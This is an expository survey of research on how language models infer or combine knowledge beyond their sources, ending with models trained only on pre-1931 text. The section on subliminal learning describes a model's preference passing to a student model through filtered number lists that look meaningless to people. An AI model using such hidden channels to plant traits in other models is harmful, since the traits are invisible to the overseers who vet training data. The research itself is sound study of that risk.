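Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third model failed because its sources were too alike. A player rated 1000 may play like one rated 1500 who makes extra random mistakes, but the same may not be true of players rated 1500 and 2000. In positions that came up often, moves did vary less in the higher-rated training sets. However, this explanation rests on only three training sets, and most middle-game positions are too rare to compare. The researchers also say that a model's ability to remove errors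 is not evidence that it can find solutions no human expert could.

### Choosing and combining experts

Abreu and colleagues distinguish three ways for a model to outperform the experts it learns from. It can average out their errors, rely on the right expert for each question, or combine knowledge that is spread across several experts. To test all three, they took a network of real-world facts, gave the people and places in it fictional names, and had simulated experts write sentences about it.

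In the test of averaging, each expert believed a random selection of false facts. With 100 experts who were each right about only 20% of the facts, a model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to the experts'.

A model that relies on the right expert can be correct even when most people share a misconception. Suppose a lawyer answers 90% of legal questions correctly but only 30% of questions about cryptography, and a cryptographer does the reverse. If each writes 80% of the text about their own subject, a model that samples from the mixture is right 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78% of the time on both subjects. On a test split equally between the subjects, the lawyer and the cryptographer each score only 60%. The model doesn't need a low temperature to outperform them, because each expert wrote most of the text about their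 own subject.

It does require people to write more about what they know. If the lawyer and the cryptographer each wrote half of the text on both subjects, the model would score 60% too. Abreu and colleagues proved that a model trained on two experts, a and b, can beat both in this way only if

average of (r_a − r_b) × (g_a − g_b) > 0

Here r is an expert's score on a question, and g is the share of the text on that question that the expert wrote. In the example, their product is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 on both subjects. In the experiments, models reached nearly perfect accuracy even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts, as long as there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about their own areas.

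Real authors may be less disciplined, but a model may have other ways to identify reliable sources. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites experiments in which some sources agreed with the rest of the training text and others contradicted it. The models learned more from the sources that agreed.

Combining knowledge is harder. If one expert knows only where a composer was born and another knows only who governs that town, neither alone can say who governs the composer's birthplace. A network of 1,000 people and places, with ten facts about each, contains 10,000 single facts but up to 100,000 two-step ones. Storing the single facts and a rule for chaining them takes much less room than storing every two-step answer. Abreu and colleagues therefore expected that a model biased towards simple solutions would learn the rule if it saw enough examples.

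They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on the single facts and on 80,000 two-step facts that individual experts knew. The model answered 34% of the two-step questions that no expert could answer, compared with 20% for a simple guessing method. Varying the wording of the single facts more raised the model's accuracy to 37%. Its accuracy rose above 60% when it wrote down the intermediate step, which splits the problem into two questions, each of which some expert can answer.

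### A city named from its distances

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could work out something that its training documents only implied. They finetuned (further trained) GPT-3.5, a post-trained OpenAI model, on statements that each gave the distance or direction between a known city and one of five hidden cities. For example, a statement might give the distance from "City 50337" to Sydney. A few accurate distances are enough to locate a city, but none of the statements identified City 50337.

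The finetuned models named the right city 56% of the time on average. When asked to pick the food common there from a list that also had foods from neighboring countries, they gave the right answer an average probability of 57%. The questions included no statements about distances, and the models could not write out their reasoning before answering.

The researchers used only known cities at least 2,000 kilometers from the hidden one, so that a nearby city couldn't reveal the answer, and added random errors to the distances so that the models couldn't match them to memorized figures. To check for lucky guesses, they measured how often a model gave the same answer when asked about a different hidden city. Separately, they tested a model that had not trained on the statements by putting up to 200 of them in its prompt. It failed, which suggests that the finetuned models had worked out the locations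 during training rather than by recalling statements when asked.

The five hidden cities were Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. A model that had learned only a rough location could often have done well by naming the most famous city nearby, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model could identify an obscure town.

Another task required the model to combine many more documents. Each document gave the result of one toss of a coin that landed heads either 70% or 80% of the time. Telling the two apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 tosses. The researchers could correctly classify 22 of 24 finetuned GPT-3.5 models by the probability each model gave to 80%, although the models often answered direct questions about the coin wrongly. In a third task, models could often write down a simple function after seeing only its inputs and outputs, but they struggled with more complex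 functions. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on the four tasks the researchers gave both. According to *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Betley and colleagues showed in 2025 that models can also describe the behavior they were trained to display.

### Facts that work in only one direction

Models can fail even at turning a sentence around, which is much easier than these inferences. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, finetuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". The model gave the right name 96.7% of the time when asked who composed the piece, but was right only 0.1% of the time when asked what Hawthorne was known for. When the facts gave the name first, the model did no better at recovering the name from the description, and it assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random one.

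Using larger models, rewording each fact and adding examples in both orders did not help. The researchers found a similar asymmetry with real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could identify the celebrity from the parent's name only 33% of the time. This evidence is weaker, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appears in GPT-4's training text, and post-training may have made the model reluctant to discuss private individuals.

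The models can reverse a fact that is in the prompt, but they have difficulty reversing facts they learned in training. Next-token prediction may explain why. Training on "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne" raises the probability of the name after the title, but does not directly raise the probability of the title after the name. By Bayes' rule, a reader who learns the fact should change both probabilities together, but a language model calculates each from a different piece of text, so the results need not agree.

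Berglund and colleagues point out that people often state the same fact in both orders, so a good predictor should give the reversed sentence a higher probability after training on the original. The models did not, so they failed both to learn this pattern in the text and to draw the logical conclusion. This counts against the objection that a model is only supposed to predict sentences and that the reversed sentence might be rare.

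Later work showed that models could learn reversal without new facts if the training task made both directions useful. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on one reversal task for GLM, which learns by filling in missing stretches of text, compared with 0% for Llama. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text once forwards and once backwards, while keeping the words within names and some other phrases in order. The models became much better at reversal.

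### Two facts that never meet

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, tested whether models can chain facts without writing down the link between them. They finetuned four models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". The training text also included 450 worked cases with both facts and the combined answer. They then asked about other couples, for instance where Russ's spouse was born.

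The models knew the separate facts and usually got the combined answer right if they could name the spouse first. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance. The result was different when the two facts appeared together:

| Where the model met the two facts | Answers without written steps |
|---|---|
| Separate finetuning documents | no better than chance |
| The same finetuning document | better than chance |
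| Both in the prompt | better than chance |
| One in finetuning, the other in the original corpus | about 20% correct |

In the last case, the researchers taught a model an invented person's favorite programming language, then asked who had created that person's favorite language. Nobody could have written down the combined answer, because the person did not exist. So models can combine facts from separate documents without writing out the steps, but they do so unreliably.

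Balesni and colleagues think the link may be stored in the wrong form. In training, the model learns to produce "Hay" after "Russ", and separately learns what to say when "Hay" appears in its input. To answer the combined question directly, it has to use its own internal answer as an input. Writing "Hay" down solves this because the model can then read the name as text. The explanation is incomplete, since the same problem should arise when one of the facts comes from the original corpus.

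The researchers also tested whether the model stored the facts in the wrong order. A transformer passes information through its layers once, so it can't use a fact from an early layer after finding the link in a later one. When they forced one model to learn the first fact in its early layers and the second in its later ones, it still failed.

The contrast with the hidden cities probably comes from what training rewards. A model that treats City 50337 as Paris can predict thousands of distances more accurately, so placing the city correctly lowers its loss. Inferring where Russ's spouse was born does not help it predict either "Russ is married to Hay" or "Hay was born in Showing". A corpus can therefore entail a fact without training rewarding the model for inferring it in advance. The 450 worked cases did reward such inferences, but perhaps too little, since Abreu and colleagues found that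 accuracy rose steadily as they added two-step examples.

Studies of models' inner workings give mixed results. A 2025 analysis by Lindsey and colleagues, cited by Balesni and colleagues, found that Claude 3.5 Haiku chains facts internally but also uses shortcuts that skip the intermediate answer. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a persistent gap between recalling facts and combining them, and reviews evidence that later layers often fail to use an intermediate answer that earlier layers have found. Correct answers to real two-step questions can also be misleading, because the training text may contain the combined answer or mention both facts on one page.

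### Procedures and stored facts

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) asked which documents had shaped a model's answers. They studied two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, and a sample of 5 million documents from the models' training corpus. They estimated each document's influence on an answer because removing each document and retraining the model would take far too much computation. Their method was similar to the one Dai and colleagues used for training sentences in their grammar study.

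The researchers compared 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, with 40 simple mathematical problems, and searched the 500 most influential documents for each answer. They found the answer for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. For the mathematical problems, the figures were 7.4% and 0%. For 13 of 20 arithmetic problems, they found the result of a step elsewhere in the sample, in documents that had not ranked among the most influential.

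The most influential documents for mathematics often showed a method instead. When the larger model calculated the slope of a line through two points, the top 100 documents always included a formula or code for calculating slopes. Documents that influenced the answer to one problem also tended to influence answers to problems of the same type with different numbers. This mostly did not happen with control questions that looked similar but needed no reasoning. Individual documents mattered less than they did for factual questions, as one would expect if the model had learned a general method from many demonstrations.

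The sample covers only a small part of the corpus, so it may have missed rare documents with the exact answers. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely for such simple arithmetic, and the relevance of the documents they found supports their view. They also didn't account for the models' later finetuning when estimating influence, and part of the similarity between problems came from how the solutions were laid out. The result is consistent with the earlier finding that GPT-J multiplies common numbers more accurately than rare ones, because a model can learn a procedure and still apply it better to familiar material.

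### Transmitting culture and adding to it

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, argue that large models are a way for people to use information that others have accumulated, and that people should not think of them primarily as intelligent agents. They compare the models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. Farrell and Cosma Shalizi restate the view in the 2026 essay *AI as Social Technology*, where they call it a category error to treat large models as self-motivated agents in the making. On this view, models transmit what people have worked out and do not innovate.

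Much of the evidence fits the view that language models combine what many authors wrote. The chess models found good moves by pooling the choices of weak players, and the simulated experts together already knew every fact that a model learned by selection. The calculations in Ruis and colleagues' study relied on methods that people had written down. A model can outperform each of its sources by combining them, just as a market price can reflect more information than any one trader has.

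The comparison with a library works less well. Swanson's two literatures, on fish oil and on Raynaud's syndrome, could sit in a library for years without being connected, and storing thousands of distances to City 50337 does not place the city on a map. A model that identifies the city as Paris after training on those distances has drawn a conclusion that none of the documents states. The conclusion is modest, and models often miss easier ones, but "transmission" is a misleading word for this unless it also covers working out what the text implies.

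These experiments cannot show whether models innovate, because the researchers knew every correct answer beforehand. Abreu and colleagues exclude the discovery of new skills from their taxonomy. A new theorem or method would be better evidence, especially from a model that developers had not rewarded for correct solutions.

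## Why computation can draw more structure from a text than its source contained

A mathematician learns something by proving a new theorem, even though the axioms already entailed it. Standard information theory has no measure of this gain, and two of its basic results seem to rule it out for both mathematicians and language models.

### Two results that seem to rule out any gain

The data-processing inequality is about a chain of three things. Let W be a fact about the world, X a text that depends on W, and Y anything a reader calculates from X, with or without the help of random numbers. Then

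I(W, Y) ≤ I(W, X)

Y depends on W only through X, so someone who already has X learns nothing more about W from Y. X and Y together therefore carry exactly I(W, X) bits about W, and Y alone cannot carry more than that.

A similar limit applies to entropy. A deterministic function f gives each input exactly one output, so H(f(X)) ≤ H(X). If a program expands a random 256-bit seed into a million bits, the output still has at most 256 bits of entropy. The rules of chess fit into a few hundred bytes and AlphaZero's training program is also short, so by this measure AlphaZero should have learned almost nothing. Its trained network, however, has tens of millions of parameters.

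The other result, from the earlier discussion of cross-entropy, is that the best model of a source is the source itself. If a short program generated the text, that program is a perfect model, so there seems to be no reason for training to produce anything more elaborate.

Both results are true, but neither accounts for computation time. The product of two 300-digit primes determines the primes, so Shannon's theory treats anyone who has seen the product as fully informed about them. But nobody knows how to recover them in a reasonable time. Someone who did recover them would gain no information in Shannon's sense, but could read messages encrypted with those primes.

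### Measuring structure by length

In the 1960s Andrei Kolmogorov proposed measuring the information in a single string by K, the length of the shortest program that prints it. A short program can print "01" a million times, while a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. Kolmogorov's measure also ignores running time, so it has its own version of the entropy limit:

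K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + a constant

A description of the input and the calculation is always enough to describe the output. The measure is also highest for pure noise, which contains nothing to learn.

Jorma Rissanen's minimum description length principle separates the two. It chooses the model that makes this total as small as possible:

length of the model + length of the data when encoded with the model

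Suppose a coin lands heads in 800 of 1,000 tosses. Recording each toss separately takes 1,000 bits. If we first use about 10 bits to state that the coin favors heads four to one, we can record the tosses in 722 bits, for a total of 732. A model that also let each toss depend on the previous one would take perhaps another 10 bits to state and typically shorten the record of the tosses by less than one bit. The best description therefore has about 10 bits of structure and 722 bits of noise.

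This approach finds little structure, though, when there is no limit on running time. Finzi and colleagues point out that a short program with enough time could reproduce the swirls of two mixing fluids by simulating them exactly. They also cite a theorem by Gregory Chaitin, which implies that nobody can prove that a particular string has more than a fixed amount of structure in this sense, often no more than a few thousand bits.

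In 1990 the engineer Wolfgang Hilberg reanalyzed Shannon's guessing experiments and conjectured that the entropy of a stretch of text grows roughly with the square root of its length. Later versions add a constant amount of entropy per letter. In either version, the mutual information between two neighboring stretches doubles when their length quadruples. In a Markov chain like Shannon's, this information soon stops growing, because only the last few letters or words of the first stretch affect the second.

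Łukasz Dębowski linked this kind of growth to facts in *On the Vocabulary of Grammar-Based Codes and the Logical Consistency of Texts* (2011). He proved that, under certain assumptions about the source, a text of length n must contain at least about n^β / log n different words if it repeatedly describes n^β independent facts. "Words" here are recurring strings that a compression program can find without knowing the language. A text that keeps describing the same world therefore needs a growing vocabulary. The theorem doesn't measure how much work it takes a reader to extract the facts.

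### Readers with limited time

In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020), Yilun Xu and colleagues define information relative to a chosen family of predictors, such as those that run fast enough. The usable information in X about Y is the amount by which access to X reduces the lowest average loss that predictors in the family can reach on Y. By this measure, decrypting a message can increase the information in it, because a limited predictor may be unable to use the encrypted version.

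Finzi and colleagues go further in two ways. They limit the time spent on finding a predictor as well as the time spent on running it, and they ask how much the predictor has to contain, in addition to how well it predicts. Let P be a program that gives every possible dataset a probability within a time limit T, and let |P| be its length in bits. The best program, P*, is the one that minimizes

|P| + average of log₂ 1/P(X)

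where X is the whole dataset. The two parts of this minimum are

epiplexity: S_T(X) = |P*|

time-bounded entropy: H_T(X) = average of log₂ 1/P*(X)

Epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity", measures how much structure a reader can find in data in a given amount of time. Time-bounded entropy measures how much still looks random to that reader. The table gives invented figures for three programs that describe the same million bits of data.

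| Program | Length in bits | Bits needed for the data | Total | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treats every bit as a coin toss | 100 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,100 | 1 second |
| Recognizes recurring patterns | 50,000 | 700,000 | 750,000 | 1 minute |
| Simulates the process exactly | 2,000 | 600,000 | 602,000 | 1 year |

If these are the only candidates, a reader with ten seconds finds 100 bits of structure, a reader with an hour finds 50,000, and a reader with two years finds 2,000. The reader with an hour needs a longer program than the one that generated the data, because the short one is too slow.

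A secure pseudorandom generator is a simple example of computation creating information for a reader with limited computing power. It stretches a seed of k bits into n bits that no reasonably fast test can distinguish from coin tosses. Finzi and colleagues prove that the output has a time-bounded entropy of nearly n bits, though its Shannon entropy is at most k. The output's epiplexity stays close to a small constant, so all of the new information is noise. The proof assumes that secure generators exist, which cryptographers believe but have not proved.

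### Reading structure off a loss curve

Nobody can search through all possible programs, so researchers estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. The simplest method uses the loss curve, adding up how far the loss on each token exceeds the trained model's loss. Suppose a model has losses of 5, 4, 3.5, 3.2 and 3 bits on five successive tokens, and the trained model's loss is 3 bits per token. The excesses are 2, 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0 bits, so the estimate is 3.7 bits of structure.

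The reasoning comes from a way of sending text called prequential coding. A sender and a receiver start with identical untrained models. The sender encodes each token with the current model, which takes as many bits as the model's loss on that token, and both then train their models on it. After 18.7 bits, the receiver has the text and the same trained model as the sender. Encoding the text with the trained model from the start would have taken only 15 bits, so the other 3.7 seem to have conveyed the model. This estimate of the information in the model is near zero for random data, because the loss never falls, and small for very simple data, because the loss falls almost immediately.

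The subtraction is a heuristic, because both totals are upper limits on the shortest possible description, and the difference between two upper limits need not be an upper limit on anything. If a more efficient code could encode the text in 14 bits given the trained model, the model's share would be 4.7 bits. The argument also doesn't guarantee that a program of the estimated length would run within the time limit.

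*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a valid code for a trained model. A student model proposes random passages, and a teacher model, usually one trained on real text, chooses which of them the student trains on. The receiver can generate the same proposals, so the sender only has to transmit which passage was chosen. This takes roughly D(teacher‖student) bits, the divergence between the two models' probabilities, so few bits are needed when the models already agree. For transformers with 100 million parameters, the heuristic gave clearly larger figures than this code.

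Finzi and colleagues used requential coding for most of their experiments. In their comparisons, the loss-curve estimate was typically several times larger than the requential estimate, but the two methods mostly ranked similar datasets in the same order. They recommend the loss curve for rough rankings.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) partly justify the heuristic in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* by proving that a nearly identical quantity is, on average, at least as large as a trained network's description length. The proof requires the network to fit its training labels almost perfectly without memorizing them too strongly, a condition nobody can check directly for a deep network. They tested the quantity only on image classifiers and left language models for future work.

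Among 540 networks trained on one set of images in their experiments, those that absorbed more bits tended to have a larger gap between their results on training images and on new ones (a correlation of 0.92). Absorbed bits can therefore be memorized details as well as structure. Most epiplexity experiments reduce memorization by using each piece of training data only once.

### Three simple rules

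A cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that all change at the same time. In the simplest kind, a cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of its two neighbors. Three cells have eight possible combinations, so eight bits are enough to specify a rule.

Finzi and colleagues showed transformers a row of 64 cells and trained them to predict the row 48 steps later. The results depended heavily on the rule:

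| Rule | Training loss | Epiplexity | Time-bounded entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | fell quickly, then leveled off | low | low |
| 30 | hardly fell | low | high |
| 54 | kept falling slowly | high | medium |

Under rule 15, each cell takes the opposite of its left neighbor's state, so after 48 steps the whole row has moved 48 places. Rule 30 produces rows that look random to a limited reader. Rule 54 produces a mixture of disorder and recurring patterns, including some that travel along the row and collide. The first row determines the last in all three cases, so the Shannon entropy of the last row given the first is zero. The programs that generate the three results are also almost the same.

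Another experiment with rule 54 compared two ways of predicting 64 steps ahead. Some models predicted the final row directly, while others wrote out 16 rows along the way, one every four steps. With little computing power, direct prediction gave the shorter total description, and its epiplexity rose as the models improved, probably because they learned more kinds of patterns and collisions. Above a certain amount of computing power, writing out the rows gave the shorter description, and epiplexity dropped abruptly because the models could now apply the simple rule repeatedly.

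Similarly, a short chess program that examined every possible continuation would play perfectly, but no computer could finish the search. A player with limited time instead needs a lot of knowledge about positions, like that stored in AlphaZero's network. The rules already determine which moves are good, so the data-processing inequality still holds. Calculation can show what follows from its input, but it can't settle facts the input leaves open.

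A reader can also learn useful structure from a process that is too chaotic to predict. In the Lorenz equations, a simplified model of air currents, tiny differences in the starting state grow until they dominate the outcome. Finzi and colleagues trained a model to predict the state so far ahead that knowing the starting state to limited precision hardly improved its loss. The model still learned the butterfly-shaped region where the state tends to end up, which is not obvious from the equations.

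### Why predicting a mystery takes more than writing one

In a 2019 talk, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever used the example of a murder mystery. Suppose the detective is about to name one of four suspects. A model that doesn't use the clues gives each name a probability of one quarter, for a loss of 2 bits. If it instead infers the answer from the clues and gives that name a probability of 0.9, the loss falls to 0.15 bits, so training favors a model that can make that inference.

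A mystery novelist can choose the murderer first and then invent clues that point to that person, so the novelist may never have to work out who did it. The reader has to work it out from the clues.

This helps with the puzzle about sources and their best models. A model that fits its source perfectly gives text the same probabilities as the source does, but a program that calculates those probabilities can be very different from one that generates the text. The theorem compares probabilities and doesn't limit how much larger the program that calculates them can be.

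Finzi and colleagues built a small version of this situation with rule 30. They took a random row of 32 cells, ran the rule for four steps, and gave a transformer the starting row with its first few cells missing. The transformer had to predict the final row one cell at a time. If h cells are missing, an ideal predictor's total loss is about h bits, one for each missing cell.

The models reached this limit for up to five hidden cells, but the computing power they needed grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, h. This fits a strategy of trying all 2^h possible starting rows (32 for five hidden cells) and ruling them out as more of the final row appears. The researchers inferred this strategy from the loss curves and did not identify it inside the models. Epiplexity also rose with h, although hiding a few cells adds almost nothing to the program that generates the data.

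Another experiment used a Markov chain with eight symbols. The model received a table of transition probabilities, with some entries missing, followed by 512 symbols generated from the full table. It could look up the entries that were present, but had to estimate the missing ones from how often each symbol had followed another earlier in the sequence.

When only part of the table was missing, the models' final losses matched the lowest loss possible using both methods. The models first learned to look up entries and later learned to estimate missing ones. Epiplexity was higher here than when the table was complete or entirely missing, because each of those cases requires only one method. The generating program always had the full table and never estimated anything.

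These models learned procedures that the source did not use. Their information about the missing entries came from evidence in the sequence. The same could happen with ordinary text, where writers usually know things that readers have to infer. However, nobody can measure the generating program behind a web page as they can for a Markov chain.

### The same games in two orders

In Shannon's theory, the order in which one reads two things makes no difference to the total:

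H(X) + H(Y | X) = H(Y) + H(X | Y)

The order of a text can change how predictable it is to a reader with limited time. The product of two large primes is easy to predict when the primes come first, but the primes still look almost random when the product comes first. Finzi and colleagues prove that such differences exist if some reversible functions are easy to compute but hard to undo. For such a function on n bits, the difference in predictability between the two orders exceeds any fixed multiple of log n once n is large enough.

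A fast model that predicts such a function well in the easy direction must therefore violate Bayes' rule, because its probabilities for the two orders will disagree somewhere. This does not explain the reversal curse, because reversing a sentence about a composer takes hardly any computation.

The researchers also trained transformers on chess games from Lichess in two formats. In one, the moves came before the final board, so the model could work out the board by following the moves. In the other, the board came first, and the model had to predict a game that would lead to it. With enough computing power, the board-first format had higher time-bounded entropy and higher epiplexity, meaning that the models predicted the games less well in this format but seemed to learn more from them.

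To test whether this extra structure was useful, they took one model trained on each format and finetuned both on two new tasks. The two models solved chess puzzles about equally well, but the board-first model was clearly better at judging which side was ahead and by how much. Each judging question started with a board, as the board-first games did, so familiarity with the format may explain part of the advantage.

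### Text and images

Finzi and colleagues measured epiplexity in 5 billion tokens each of web text, chess games and small grayscale images, with the same limit on computing power. Text had the most epiplexity and images the least, although the images contained the most information in total. More than 99% of the information in the images was random, mostly the exact brightness of individual pixels. Even in text, epiplexity was only a tiny part of the total information.

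Qiu and colleagues later found the same order for text and images, with far less structure in random strings and in simple repetition. Three people worked on both papers, so this isn't an independent replication.

To estimate epiplexity for much larger datasets, Finzi and colleagues used published formulas for how loss falls as models train on more data. With plenty of computing power, the estimate for a dataset of D tokens approaches

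S = β/(1 − β) × D₀^β × D^(1 − β)

where β and D₀ describe how quickly the loss falls. The published values for text are about 0.285 and 1.5 billion. For a trillion tokens, and after conversion to bits, the formula gives roughly 90 billion bits, or 11 gigabytes. This is about 3% of the total information in the text, but the estimate relies on the loss-curve heuristic and on formulas fitted to smaller training runs.

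The result also depends on how researchers divide the data into tokens. In the same extrapolation, images had much more epiplexity when the tokens came from a learned code for image content than when they came from individual pixels. The comparison between text and images therefore partly reflects how each was encoded.

They also reanalyzed an experiment with Adaptive Data Optimization, a method for choosing training text that favors the parts of the corpus on which the loss is currently falling fastest. Language models trained this way did better on a set of standard tasks and on two other text collections, and their training data had higher estimated epiplexity. The better results on other text are more informative than the higher estimate, which is unsurprising because the method selects for falling loss and the estimate measures it.

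### Owls in lists of numbers

What a learner can get from data also depends on the learner's starting point. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a language model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed any answers that contained more than numbers, then finetuned another copy of the original model on the rest. The copy named the owl as its favorite animal about 12% of the time before this training and about 60% of the time afterwards.

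People see nothing about owls in these numbers, and models built on a different base model generally did not pick up the preference. The researchers also proved a related result for a simplified case. If a teacher and a student start with the same weights and the teacher changes slightly, then training the student for one small step to imitate the teacher's outputs cannot move the student away from the teacher, whatever the outputs are about.

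This is consistent with the data-processing inequality, because the numbers came from the owl-loving model and could carry information about it. The shared weights let the student absorb a trait from numbers that an unrelated reader would treat as noise.

Earlier knowledge can also leave a learner with less to discover. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the theory to markets, considers a program that simulates financial crises. A learner who sees only the simulated prices may have to work out how a crisis spreads. If the learner also receives the program's code, the epiplexity of the prices can fall sharply.

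### What remains unproved

The proofs guarantee far less structure than the experiments suggest. Finzi and colleagues prove that, if some functions are hard to undo, there are n-bit datasets whose epiplexity grows at least in proportion to log n. For a trillion bits, log₂ n is only about 40. The proof also does not identify any such dataset, so the estimate of billions of bits for text depends entirely on training experiments.

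Two of the theory's claims are conjectures. The researchers think there is probably no fixed limit on how far a dataset's epiplexity can exceed the length of the program that generated it, even for readers with somewhat more time than that program used. They also define a kind of emergence in which readers with less time find ever more structure than readers with more time. They expect Conway's Game of Life, a two-dimensional cellular automaton, to meet this definition, but have not proved it.

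Another difficulty is that the definition covers every program that runs within the time limit, while the experiments test only transformers trained in particular ways. A better training method might find a shorter description and change the result. Qiu and colleagues note that even their valid code still counts information that the model has since forgotten.

Epiplexity also leaves out the process of learning. *A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (2026) describes it as a static measure of how much structure is available in principle, regardless of how learning happens. That paper studies the irreversible costs of learning instead, and presents its work as complementary to epiplexity. *Compositional Objectives* (2026), a paper on training methods, points out that both ways of estimating epiplexity take too much compute to guide a model at each training step.

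High epiplexity also does not guarantee that a model will do well on other tasks, as Finzi and colleagues stress. Epiplexity counts all learnable structure equally, whether or not it is useful. A model could learn hundreds of collision patterns from rule 54 and still be unable to translate a sentence. Text may be so useful for training because its structure concerns the things people ask models about, and epiplexity does not measure that relevance.

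## 2025 to 2026: models trained only on old text, and what new theorems show

Suppose a model can work out 40% of the answers on a test, and its training corpus contains 30% of the answers. If it remembers those and works out 40% of the rest, it scores 58%. Such contamination makes models look more capable than they are. Developers search for copies of test questions, but a search for exact wording can miss a paraphrase, a translation or a forum thread about the answer.

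A corpus that ends at a known date avoids much of this problem. Python did not exist in 1930, so a model trained only on text from before then cannot have memorized any Python programs. An early cutoff removes whole subjects at once, whereas researchers who remove one construction from a corpus, as in the grammar experiments, have to find every instance of it. The cutoff does not rule out memorization in older subjects, since a Victorian arithmetic book may contain the same sum as a modern test.

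### A model that stops at 1930

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) present a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of pre-1931 English text from books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court cases. They also trained a second model on modern web text, with the same design and the same amount of computation, so that differences between the two models would come from the text.

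To see whether old text could prepare a model to program, the team used HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks, and put a few other Python functions in the prompt as examples. They tested pairs of models of several sizes, one trained on old text and one on the web. Each model had 100 attempts at each problem and passed if at least one attempt was right. This measure is pass-at-k, with k = 100. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then

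pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that gets a problem right 1% of the time therefore has a 63% chance of passing at k = 100.

Even by this generous measure, the models trained on old text solved far fewer problems than those trained on the web, though they slowly improved with more training computation. Every correct program was either a single line, such as one that adds two numbers, or a small change to an example in the prompt.

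One problem supplied a function that encodes a word by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, which turns "coach" into "htfhm", and asked for a function that decodes the result. The model copied the encoding function and changed a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It might, but the model had 100 attempts and could have succeeded by luck. A model that copied the function and randomly flipped the sign in 2% of its attempts would have an 87% chance of writing the right program at least once. Levine and colleagues do not report the success rate per attempt, which would be more informative.

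Still, these are working programs in a language that no author in the corpus had seen. The prompt supplied the rules of Python, and the corpus supplied English, algebra and probably some writing about ciphers. The model did a task that no passage in the corpus demonstrates, though a very easy one.

The twin also did better on standard tests of knowledge, but many of the questions are about things that did not exist in 1930. Removing those questions roughly halved the gap. The two models performed similarly on basic language understanding and numeracy, which suggests that models can learn these skills from very different collections of text, not only from the web.

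Scanning errors may explain part of the remaining gap. Nobody published digitally in 1930, so software had to transcribe every page from a scan, and it often garbled the words. In a separate experiment, models trained on such text reached 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions of the same pages. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. Levine and colleagues also point to differences in subject matter, so the comparison with the twin does not measure the effect of the date alone.

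### Surprise at the future

The team also measured how well talkie predicts short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events from a *New York Times* feature. Its loss per byte was higher for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then leveled off. An increase of only 0.1 bits per byte makes a 100-byte description about a thousand times less probable.

Some of the rise may come from vocabulary. A model whose training text never included the name "Khrushchev" will give a low probability to any sentence containing it, however predictable the event. *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, shows a similar effect in the other direction. When researchers compared the probabilities that models gave to possible answers, talkie's base model did best, and some modern models did worse than chance because the authentic answers were written in an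 old-fashioned style.

The ranking changed when the models had to write their own answers. Talkie's base model scored 20 on knowledge questions, while Gemini 3.7 Flash, a recent Google model, scored 98. Base models often fail to answer questions in the expected way, but talkie's chat version scored only 23. A model can therefore be very good at recognizing a period's style and still score much lower on questions about that period than a larger model trained on modern text.

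### Text from after the cutoff

The method depends on correct dates. A library may list the wrong year for a book, or a novel from 1925 may include an introduction from 1960. Levine and colleagues filtered the corpus with a program that looks for anachronistic phrases, but it missed some documents. An earlier 7-billion-parameter version of talkie had learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the laws of the New Deal. The 13-billion-parameter version has also learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

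Yet The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* (2026) reports that talkie called a second world war unlikely when asked directly. Talking to a model is evidently a poor way to find out what later text has leaked into its training corpus.

Leaks of later text into the training data affect some tests more than others. A few misdated books about World War II would make a model seem better at predicting the events of the 1940s, but they would not help it write Python.

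Post-training adds more modern influence. Levine and colleagues first trained talkie to answer questions with material from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. Then Claude Sonnet 4.6, a modern Anthropic model, judged talkie's answers, and they trained it toward the ones Claude rated higher. A last round used conversations between talkie and another Claude model. After this training, the 7-billion-parameter version wrote in lists, as modern chatbots do. Only the base model can therefore test what old text alone teaches, and the leaks affect that test too.

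In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) tried another approach to post-training with TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters and a corpus of 54 billion tokens that ends in 1913. They restricted its example answers to vocabulary from historical documents. This keeps out modern words, but the answers could still be organized in a modern way.

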